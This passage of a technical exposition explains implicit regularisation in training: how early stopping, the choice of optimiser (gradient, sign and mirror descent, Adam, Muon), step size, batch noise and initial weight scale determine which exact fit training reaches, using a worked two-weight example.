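Stopping gradient descent early also keeps weights small, without any penalty in the objective. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare it with ridge regression for linear models. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from zero. The comparison is simplest along the principal directions of the inputs. Let s be the average squared size of the inputs along one of these directions. After time t, gradient flow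 has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance to the least-squares solution in that direction. Ridge regression covers a fraction s/(s + λ). The two are equal when

λ = s / (e^(ts) − 1)

The two-weight example has one training input, (1, 2), so the data vary in only one direction, with s = 1² + 2² = 5. Stopping at time t gives exactly the ridge solution for λ = 5/(e^(5t) − 1), and both methods leave the weights at zero in the perpendicular direction. When the data vary in several directions, each direction needs its own λ. The table compares stopping at t = 1 with ridge regression at λ = 1 in three directions.

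| s | Fraction covered by early stopping | Fraction covered by ridge | λ needed to match early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.83 | 0.034 |

Early stopping is therefore equivalent to a squared penalty that is much weaker in the directions where the inputs vary most. Ali and colleagues show that the early-stopped estimate is also the exact Bayes estimate for a normal prior whose variances correspond to this penalty. But those variances depend on the training inputs, so a new example changes the prior and can break the fixed-odds property.

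This difference in inductive bias often has little effect on accuracy. With λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge regression, whatever the true weights are. If one tunes both methods optimally and averages over true weights with no preferred direction, the ratio is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, it was 1.004.

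The matching penalty also depends on the optimiser. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (2022) matches time t to λ = 2/t² instead of 1/t. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) cites earlier work that relates coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, to the lasso penalty. Early stopping is not always as good as a penalty. In a high-dimensional setting, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can come close to the optimal error, while the best stopping time can do so only in degenerate cases. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that stopping early helps when the ridge penalty is too weak, but not when the penalty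 has its best value.

For more complicated training, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the equivalent penalty from the trained model. If the loss still has a slope where training stops, they look for a penalty whose slope would cancel it. In linear regression with ten weights, they recovered the full early-stopping penalty by combining runs on several data sets. From one run they could fit only a simplified penalty, which differed from the theoretical one. Yet training with this simplified penalty and no early stopping gave exactly the same weights as early stopping had, so one run cannot identify the penalty, just as it cannot identify a prior.

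Rudoler and colleagues had less success with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the best-fitting ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining slope. Networks retrained with this penalty instead of dropout did not match the originals' test performance. These results are evidence against describing dropout as a single ridge penalty, but a more flexible penalty that depends on the data might do better.

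### Training with the penalties switched off

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether explicit regularisation explains much of the success of large networks on new data, as many researchers then believed. They first trained image classifiers on random labels. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, several standard networks still reached a training accuracy of 99% or more, while their test accuracy was about 10%, the level of chance. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels without dropout and weight decay and 91% with them, so these penalties were far too weak to prevent memorisation. However, AlexNet, a smaller network, failed to fit random labels when it had weight decay.

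They then trained on the true labels with different regularisers switched on. One of these, data augmentation, adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network and data | Augmentation and weight decay | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
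| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84 (also with dropout) | 72.95 | 67.18 | 59.80 |

On CIFAR10, weight decay changed the accuracy of these networks by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". But on ImageNet, switching off all regularisation, including augmentation, lowered accuracy by 18 points, and augmentation alone recovered 13 of them. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) argues that augmentation differs from weight decay and dropout because it does not reduce the range of functions that a network can effectively learn, and that it can provide all of their gains by itself. In Bayesian terms, augmentation changes the data rather than the prior on the weights.

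A small norm (the length of the weight vector) did not reliably indicate good predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs, and took the solution with the smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. Preprocessing changes the features that the weights multiply, so the two norms measure different things.

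With no penalty, the matching prior on the weights is flat, so it does not favour any exact fit over another. The small Inception network still classified 86% of new images correctly when trained this way, although other weights would have fit the same training images and misclassified nearly all new ones. Penalties therefore cannot explain why training reached weights that work on new images. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication, describes a renewed interest in explaining this by the learning algorithm.

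## The search procedure: what training selects without a penalty

Without a penalty, which exact fit training reaches depends on where the weights start and how the optimiser moves them. Researchers call the resulting preference implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, because it is not part of the objective.

### Gradient descent ends at the nearest exact fit

In a linear model, the weights affect the loss on an example only through the prediction w·x, so the gradient of that loss is always a multiple of the input x. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. This is why gradient descent from (0, 0) moves straight to (1, 2) in the two-weight example, where the only training input is (1, 2).

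Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, use this fact to show that the end point is the exact fit closest to the start. Let w₀ be the start, w* the exact fit where training ends, and v any other exact fit. Since w* and v give the same prediction for every training input x, (v − w*)·x = 0. But w* − w₀ is a sum of multiples of those inputs, so v − w* is perpendicular to it, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

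‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w*‖² + ‖w* − w₀‖²

So v is farther from the start than w* is. For instance, the squared distance from the exact fit (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 5, and the squared distance from (1, 2) to the origin is also 5. These add up to 10, the squared distance from (3, 1) to the origin.

The proof holds for any step size, provided that training converges to an exact fit. The same argument covers SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, because a batch's gradient is also a combination of training inputs. It also covers momentum if the weights start at zero. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) extends the result to gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step, and to normalised gradients. Both methods change the length of a step but not its direction.

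Gradient descent from zero thus ranks exact fits by the length of their weight vectors, as an extremely weak ridge penalty does. This ranking is the same for every data set, so a fixed penalty fully describes the search in this case. (A different start gives a different ranking.)

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for training a normal distribution over the weights instead of a single setting of them. For a linear model with a suitable parametrisation of the covariance, gradient descent on the expected loss, started at the prior, ends at the minimiser closest to the prior. Closeness is measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Standard variational inference, a common way to approximate the Bayesian posterior, uses the Kullback–Leibler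 divergence instead, so the trained distribution is generally not the usual approximate posterior.

### Three searches on the two-weight example

Other optimisers use the same gradient but move the weights differently. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient component. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest component. In the two-weight example the component for w2 is always twice the component for w1, so with very small steps from (0, 0) each search moves in a straight line:

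| Search | Direction | Exact fit reached | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 1) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

The model, data, loss and start are identical in all three rows.

Each search is a form of steepest descent, which chooses the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of distance moved, but each uses a different measure of distance, or norm. Gradient descent uses Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), under which moving one unit along (1, 2) raises the prediction by √5, about 2.24. Sign descent uses the largest change in any weight (the ℓ∞ norm), so increasing both weights by one counts as one unit and raises the prediction by 3. Greedy coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), so the best one-unit step changes only w2 and raises the prediction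 by 2.

With one training example, the best direction never changes, so each search ends at the exact fit nearest to the start under its own norm. Greedy coordinate descent therefore gives the same result as an extremely weak lasso penalty, and sign descent gives the same result as an extremely weak penalty on the largest weight. But Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples and three weights, in which steepest descent under the ℓ4/3 norm does not end at the nearest exact fit, even as the step size shrinks to zero.

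Mirror descent applies the gradient to a transformed version of the weights, such as their logarithms, and then transforms back. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, for any number of examples, if mirror descent reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from the starting weights. Bregman divergence is a measure of difference that depends on the transformation. With logarithms and a start of (1, 1), the weights in the two-weight example always have the form (a, a²), and training ends at about (1.35, 1.82). The step size does not affect which exact fit training reaches, but some kinds of momentum do.

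Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, divides a running average of each gradient component by a running estimate of that component's size. Ghane and colleagues analyse a simplified version without the averaging, which divides each component g by |g| + ε, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the gradient is much larger than ε, the update is close to sign descent. Once the gradient is much smaller, the update is close to gradient descent. For the two-weight example, with the loss ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² and infinitely small steps from zero, one can work out the final value of w1:

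w1 = 5/3 − (ε/9)·ln(1 + 6/ε)

This is 1.66 for ε = 0.01, 1.45 for ε = 1 and 1.02 for ε = 100, so a constant added for numerical safety can move the solution almost all the way from the sign-descent fit to the gradient-descent fit. With larger steps, the solution also depends on the step size. Ghane and colleagues ran this update on the same input, (1, 2), with a target of 0 and a start of (1, 1), and found that different step sizes led to different exact fits. They also bound how far such methods can end from the gradient-descent solution. The bound is proportional to the distance between that solution and the start, so changing the optimiser may matter little when fine-tuning a model that already almost fits.

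### Classification and the widest margin

In two-class classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and a linear model with weights w predicts the label of an input x from the sign of w·x. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is the example's score. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights, so if some weights classify every example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss without changing any label. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so training has no exact fit at which to stop.

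Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction converges to the one with the widest margin, which means that the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The theorem assumes that:

- the model is linear, and some boundary through the origin separates the two classes;
- the loss falls smoothly towards zero, with a slope that shrinks exponentially, as in the logistic loss;
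- the step size is constant and below a limit that depends on the data.

Under these conditions, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with score m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with a score of 1 contributes about 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 2. When the weights are ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights, and the weights become a combination of those examples, which is the condition for the widest margin. The effect of the starting weights becomes negligible as the weights grow, whereas in regression it is permanent.

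Convergence to the widest margin is very slow. The gap shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap requires squaring t. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 by SGD with momentum, although the theorem doesn't cover such a network. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss on the held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard bounds guarantee a lower error on new data when the margin is larger, which helps explain why wide-margin solutions predict well.

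For steepest descent, classification is simpler than regression. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent under any norm, from any starting point, reaches the widest margin under that norm. They also cite an earlier result that an ℓp penalty leads to the widest ℓp margin as its strength shrinks to zero, so for these norms the search and a vanishing penalty agree in the limit. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2), with the label +1. Gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 2), sign descent approaches (1, 1), and greedy coordinate descent approaches (0, 1). For the new input (3, −2), sign descent then predicts +1, while the other two predict −1.

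### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Adam resembles sign descent, so one would expect it to favour the widest ℓ∞ margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that it does for linear classifiers when ε is zero, under mild conditions and with decreasing step sizes. Earlier work that they cite shows that when ε is positive, the gradients eventually become small relative to ε, so Adam behaves like gradient descent and reaches the widest ℓ2 margin. Zhang and colleagues argue that the result for ε = 0 describes practice better, because the default value is 10⁻⁸ and people seldom train until the gradients are that small. In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not converged to the widest ℓ2 margin after two million passes through a small data set, which is consistent with this argument.

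The batch size can also change which margin Adam maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam maximizes the ℓ2 margin when it processes one example at a time, but the ℓ∞ margin when each step uses all the data. On other data sets, the norm in which per-sample Adam maximizes the margin depends on the data. Signum, sign descent with momentum, maximizes the ℓ∞ margin at any batch size.

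AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient, so the decay no longer acts as a squared penalty. According to a 2024 result by Xie and Li that Zhang, Zou and Cao describe, if AdamW converges, its end point satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for a problem with a limit on the largest weight. Sign descent with weight decay shows why. If each step changes a weight by η(−sign(g) − λw), the weight stops growing when it reaches 1/λ. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, both weights stop at 1 and the prediction for the training input is 3 instead of 5. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so very small steps still lead to the exact fit (5/3, 5/3), but a ridge penalty of any strength pulls the solution away from an exact fit.

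Muon, a newer optimiser used in training large language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix stretches its inputs along perpendicular directions by various factors, called its singular values. Muon keeps the gradient matrix's directions but sets all its singular values close to one. If they are exactly one and there is no momentum, this is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that idealised Muon favours the widest margin under this norm.

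Practical implementations only approximate the replacement, because computing it exactly takes a lot of computation for large matrices. They divide the gradient by its overall size plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then apply a polynomial five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with these choices Muon instead reaches the widest margin under the Frobenius norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of all the matrix entries, as gradient descent does. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the division leaves a tiny matrix. For tiny inputs the polynomial does little more than multiply by a number, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient.

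Removing the constant does not restore the spectral preference. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the only training input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius preference gives the two diagonal weights a ratio of 2 to 1, and the spectral preference makes them equal. Applying a cubic polynomial once, with no constant, gives a ratio of 11 to 7, which matches neither. Wu and colleagues can recover the spectral margin by slowly increasing how many times they apply the polynomial during training.

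These theorems describe the limit of endless training. Practical Muon approaches gradient descent only after its gradients fall well below 10⁻⁷, and even then its direction changes slowly, so a model whose training stops earlier may still show the spectral preference. Predicting what Adam or Muon will select therefore requires knowing the length of training and the size of the constant, as well as which optimiser is used. Regression with Muon is a separate problem, for which *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) finds that when the loss can reach zero, Muon's bias differs from minimising the sum of the singular values.

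### What the step size adds

Gradient descent takes straight steps and so departs slightly from the continuous path of gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculate the effect of this departure. Let g be the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and η the step size. Starting from w, one step of gradient descent leads to

w − ηg

while following gradient flow for a time η leads to

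w − ηg + (η²/2)·Hg + smaller terms

The two differ by (η²/2)·Hg. To make a continuous path match gradient descent, we can add a correction of −(η/2)·Hg to its velocity, which over a time η cancels the difference. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², this correction equals −(η/4) times the gradient of ‖g‖². Gradient descent therefore approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖²

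The extra term penalises regions where the loss is steep, and the penalty grows with the step size. The term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so adding it leaves the set of exact fits unchanged and can only affect which of them training reaches. The approximation holds for moderate step sizes.

In the two-weight model, the squared gradient is ten times the loss, so the modified loss is (1 + 2.5η)·L. The extra factor speeds up training without changing its direction, as the nearest-fit proof requires. The step size matters when the prediction depends on products of weights. Barrett and Dherin's example is a model that multiplies its input by u·v. With an input of 1, a target of 1 and a start of u = 2, v = 0, gradient flow ends with u² + v² = 4.47, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 ends with 4.32. The larger steps end at smaller weights, in a flatter region where small changes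 in the weights raise the loss less. But all exact fits of this model compute the same function, so the step size does not change its final predictions.

With two products the predictions can change too. If we write the two-weight model with w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2, the squared gradient is

(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² · [(u1² + v1²) + 4(u2² + v2²)]

Besides speeding up training, the extra term shrinks the factors of w2 four times as fast as those of w1, because the second input is twice as large as the first. If the training input were (2, 1), the factors of w1 would shrink four times as fast instead. So the preference that the step size adds depends on the data, unlike the ridge and lasso rankings.

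Barrett and Dherin also found that larger step sizes led networks trained on handwritten digits to flatter regions and lower test error. Because the step size could affect test error in other ways, they also added a multiple of ‖∇L‖² to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR10. The result supports their explanation but doesn't show that the implicit term is the main reason ordinary training works.

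For Adam, the effect usually has the opposite sign. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that Adam's correction involves roughly the sum of the absolute gradient components, and that it typically hinders the reduction of this sum. A larger step size therefore does not necessarily favour flat regions under every optimiser.

### What batch noise adds

In SGD, each step uses the loss L_B of one batch B. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that the same correction applies batch by batch, so each step approximately follows L_B + (η/4)·‖∇L_B‖². The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of their average plus their variance, so the extra term, averaged over batches, penalises differences between the batch gradients as well as steepness. Two settings of the weights with the same full gradient can have different penalties.

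Noise also affects how a product of weights divides between its factors. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) studies the product w = u·v. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but each SGD step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where η is the step size and g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to w. If the batches keep producing non-zero slopes and η is not too large, u² − v² shrinks to zero and the two factors end up equal in size.

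They then measure how much of the weight space near these balanced settings corresponds to each value of w. The result is proportional to 1/|w|, which is equivalent to a penalty of ln|w| and favours values near zero. This step assumes that w changes much faster than the balance between its factors. The balancing also needs continuing noise, because if training reaches weights that fit every example exactly, the slope is zero for every batch and u² − v² stays at its current value.

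### Different solutions or only different speeds

Researchers often compare optimisers by how quickly they reduce the loss. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimisers also determine which solutions training finds, and that designers should choose them partly on that basis.

Their main experiments compare Shampoo with more common optimisers. Shampoo rescales the gradient using relationships between weights, while Adam and AdamW rescale each weight separately. A small network learned three versions of a digit-recognition task one after another, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. The experimenters tuned each optimiser separately and, in each of ten runs, started them all from the same weights. After the third task, networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy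 across all three, ahead of those trained with SGD and AdamW. Their hidden units also varied along fewer independent directions.

In another experiment, a network saw the digits two at a time and trained on each pair for one pass. It kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, but with Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, even with a smaller step size. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to more compact representations that interfere less with one another. The experiments show that the networks differed in more than training speed, but they do not isolate this cause. The networks were also very small, and the paper presents the experiments as close to thought experiments.

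*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs at the same training loss to separate the effect of speed from other effects. In controlled experiments, most of the effect of step size then disappeared, but the effect of how strongly an Adam-like optimiser rescales each weight remained. The experiments measured how updates divide among the weights, so on their own they do not show that the trained functions differ.

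If optimisers do select different solutions, an explicit penalty might still have the same effect. Pascanu and colleagues cite work by Fort and others, who found that a penalty that ignores gradients cannot easily replace the optimiser's effect. Jonas Geiping and colleagues found in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) that training on the full data set at every step can match the accuracy of SGD on CIFAR10 with explicit regularisation, including a penalty on the size of the loss gradients. The two findings are compatible because this penalty uses gradients. It also depends on the training data, so it does not correspond to a prior that could be written down beforehand. And since two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, matching SGD's accuracy doesn't establish that the penalty selects the same functions.

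## Initialisation: how the starting point interacts with search and penalties

So far, most searches on the two-weight example have begun at (0, 0). Neural networks rarely start there, because when every weight is zero, most gradients are zero and training can't start. How much their random starting weights affect the trained function depends on the penalty, the optimiser and the length of training.

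### A non-zero start in the two-weight example

If gradient descent starts at (2, 0), it still moves only along (1, 2), and it ends at (2.6, 1.2), the exact fit nearest to that start. The prediction for the new input (1, 0) is now 2.6 instead of 1. To see where the difference comes from, split the start into two parts:

(2, 0) = (0.4, 0.8) + (1.6, −0.8)

The first part lies along the training input (1, 2), and training overwrites it. The second part, (1.6, −0.8), is perpendicular to that input, so it has no effect on the prediction there. The loss has no slope in that direction, so training never changes the second part.

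A penalty does have a slope there. If we add ½λ(w1² + w2²) to the loss and take very small steps, the leftover shrinks at the rate λ. After a training time T of more than about one unit, the weights are very close to

5/(5 + λ) · (1, 2) + e^(−λT) · (1.6, −0.8)

The first term is the ridge solution, and the second is the remaining effect of the starting point. The table gives the prediction for (1, 0). With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

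| Penalty and training time | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| λ = 0.01, T = 10 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| λ = 0.01, T = 100 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| λ = 0.01, T = 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every row, the prediction for the training input is within about 0.01 of the target, so the training loss barely reflects changes in the last column. When training starts from (0, 0), the penalty and the training time hardly affect the prediction in the last column. When it starts from (2, 0), the same penalty lowers that prediction by 0.15, 1.01 or 1.60, depending on when training stops. In principle, an extremely weak penalty selects a single solution, but training must run for several times 1/λ to reach it.

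In this linear model, once training has fitted the data, the weights are approximately at the exact fit nearest to e^(−λT) times the starting weights. For T = 100, this shrunken starting point is (0.74, 0), and the exact fit nearest to it is (1.59, 1.71). The shrunken starting point does not depend on the data, so for a fixed start, penalty and training time, the ranking of exact fits by distance from it is the same for every data set. The approximation requires that λ is small and that training has converged in every direction in which the inputs vary. If training stops before it has converged, the data-dependent effects of early stopping return.

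### A start that changes the kind of preference

When the prediction depends on products of weights, the start can do more than move the centre of the ranking. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a diagonal linear network, which computes a linear function but writes each of its weights as

w = u² − v²

Every u and v starts at the same value α. This makes every w zero, so the starting function is the same for every α.

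Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to one of the w's. Gradient flow changes u at the rate −2g·u and v at the rate +2g·v. Each changes in proportion to its own size, so u is α times an exponential and v is α times the inverse of that exponential. With a single training input x, the slope g for each weight is always a multiple of the matching component of x, and the result is

w_i = 2α² · sinh(ν·x_i)

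Here sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and ν is the single number that makes the prediction fit the target. In the two-weight example, ν satisfies 2α²·[sinh(ν) + 2·sinh(2ν)] = 5, which gives ν ≈ 0.447 for α = 1.

| α | w1, the prediction for (1, 0) | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

A large start gives the same answer as an extremely weak ridge penalty, and a small start approaches (0, 2.5), the answer of an extremely weak lasso penalty. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of examples. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one that minimises

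Q(w) = α² · Σ q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, w_i/α² is close to zero. For z near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so Q ranks exact fits by the sum of squared weights. When α is small, q(z) grows like |z|·ln|z|. The logarithm is then nearly the same for all non-negligible weights, so the ranking approaches one by the sum of absolute values. For a given α, one can write down Q before seeing any data, so the starting point here has the same effect as a penalty.

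The penalty that gradient flow implicitly minimises differs from distance to the start, measured in the u's and v's. The proof that training finds the nearest exact fit doesn't apply here, because it requires a prediction that is linear in the adjustable weights. For α = 0.1, the nearest exact fit has w1 = 0.03, but gradient flow ends at 0.16. Woodworth and colleagues compare how the penalty and the distance rank solutions, and find that the rankings agree in the limits of small and large α but differ in between.

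The ranking also depends on the units of the target, because Q measures each weight relative to α². If the target were 500 instead of 5, a start of α = 1 would give weights of about (15.5, 242), in the same ratio as for α = 0.1 in the table. How small α must be to approximate the lasso's choice also depends on the inputs. If the training input were (1.8, 2) and the target were still 5, the lasso would again choose (0, 2.5), but w1 would be about 0.70 for α = 0.01 and still 0.14 for α = 0.000001. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α may have to be exponentially small before the ranking approaches the sum of absolute values, whereas a moderately large α is enough for it to approach the sum of squares. They suggest that this is why experimenters had found it hard to demonstrate the small-start limit.

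When w = u^D − v^D, a small start leads to the smallest sum of absolute values of w at any depth D, and with more layers the start does not need to be nearly as small. A weak squared penalty on the u's and v's instead ranks functions by the sum of |w|^(2/D), which matches the sum of absolute values for two layers but not for three or more.

### Kernel and rich regimes

The two ends of the table are examples of the kernel regime and the rich regime. With α = 10, u only has to grow from 10 to 10.025 for w1 to reach 1. The slope of the prediction with respect to u is 2u times the input, so it also changes by only a quarter of a percent. Throughout training, the network therefore behaves like a linear model whose features are the initial slopes. This is a kernel method with features fixed before training begins. With α = 0.01, u must grow about 158-fold for w2 to reach 2.49, and the slope grows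 by the same factor. The features then depend on the data, so this regime is also called feature learning.

The difference matters most when few of the inputs are relevant. If only r of d true weights are non-zero, minimising the sum of absolute values finds a good solution from a number of examples proportional to r·ln d, while minimising the sum of squares needs a number proportional to d. In such problems a smaller α tends to improve predictions on new inputs. It also slows training, because all the gradients vanish at u = v = 0 and training takes longer to move away from that point when it starts close to it. If training time is fixed, α can therefore be too small for the model to fit the data.

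Woodworth and colleagues tested ordinary networks by multiplying the standard random initial weights by α. On handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units had a test error of about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, although every network fit all its training labels. Training only the output layer, on top of fixed random features, gave a test error of 2.7%, so large initial weights removed most of the benefit of training the hidden layer. A deeper network on CIFAR10 behaved similarly. In all their experiments, the standard initialisation, α = 1, was near the edge of the kernel regime.

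Whether a model is in the kernel regime depends on the number of units as well as the size of each weight. When a model multiplies two matrices of random weights, its output is a sum over hidden units in which many terms cancel, so a very wide model can be in the kernel regime even if its output is small at the start.

Starting from small weights does not favour sparse solutions in every architecture. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a two-layer fully connected linear network, where each hidden unit receives all the inputs, extremely small initial weights lead to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The features change a great deal during training, yet the preference among exact fits is the one a ridge penalty would give.

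### The relative scale of the layers

Squaring a single weight u treats two layers as if their weights were always equal. Azulay and colleagues drop this assumption by replacing u² with a product a·b of an input weight and an output weight, and v² with a second such product that starts at the same values. The solution for one training input becomes

w_i = (a² + b²) · sinh(ν·x_i)

where a and b are the starting values. What matters is thus a² + b² and not the product a·b, although it is the product that enters the prediction.

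In the two-weight example, starting from a = b = 0.1 gives a product of 0.01, and training ends with w1 = 0.16, as in the earlier table. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.01 gives the same product, but w1 ends at 0.81, most of the way to the ridge answer. When a is much larger than b, training at first changes almost only b, and a model in which only b changes is linear in its adjustable weights.

Azulay and colleagues measure the imbalance with a "shape" s = (|b| − |a|)/(|b| + |a|), which is zero for equal layers and approaches 1 or −1 as one layer dominates. The regime depends on |a·b|/(1 − s²), which equals the square of the average of |a| and |b|. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, of which five were truly non-zero, a strongly unbalanced start gave large errors even when the overall scale was very small.

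The shape also affects the preference in another way. Woodworth and colleagues show that if different inputs have different starting scales, a large start ranks exact fits by a weighted sum of squares, in which weights with a larger starting scale are penalised less. If the shape stays fixed while the overall scale shrinks towards zero, the shape no longer affects the preference in the limit.

### How penalties and step sizes change the effective start

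In the diagonal network, a penalty shrinks the start just as it shrank the leftover in the linear model, but with different consequences. Adding ½λ(u² + v²) for every pair multiplies each u and v by e^(−λT) over a time T, on top of the changes from the loss. If we then switch the penalty off and train to an exact fit, training ends where it would have ended from a start of α·e^(−λT). With α = 1 and λT = 2.3, the effective start is 0.1, so the prediction for (1, 0) is 0.16 instead of 0.92. The penalty has changed the preference from nearly ridge-like to nearly lasso-like, even though it is no longer in the objective when training ends.

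*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression with a class of parametrisations that includes the diagonal network. The penalty's lasting effect depends on its strength added up over training, so a strong penalty applied for a short time can have the same lasting effect as a weak one applied for a long time. In the paper's experiment with an image classifier, switching weight decay off halfway through fine-tuning on ImageNet improved validation accuracy by up to slightly more than one percentage point over constant weight decay, at a similar level of sparsity. This result is only suggestive, because the network does not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

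When the start is large and the penalty small, the change of preference can come late and suddenly. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analyse networks in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They begin from weights of scale α, chosen so that the initial output is zero. For a long time the penalty shrinks the weights to about α·e^(−λt) times their initial direction, and the network fits the data as a kernel method. The scale falls to one at

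t = (ln α)/λ

As the starting scale α grows and the penalty λ shrinks, a network stopped at 99% of the critical time provably still has the kernel solution. Soon after the critical time, training reaches a solution that satisfies the optimality conditions for the widest margin (in classification) or the smallest weights (in regression). Halving λ doubles the critical time, and so does raising α from 10 to 100.

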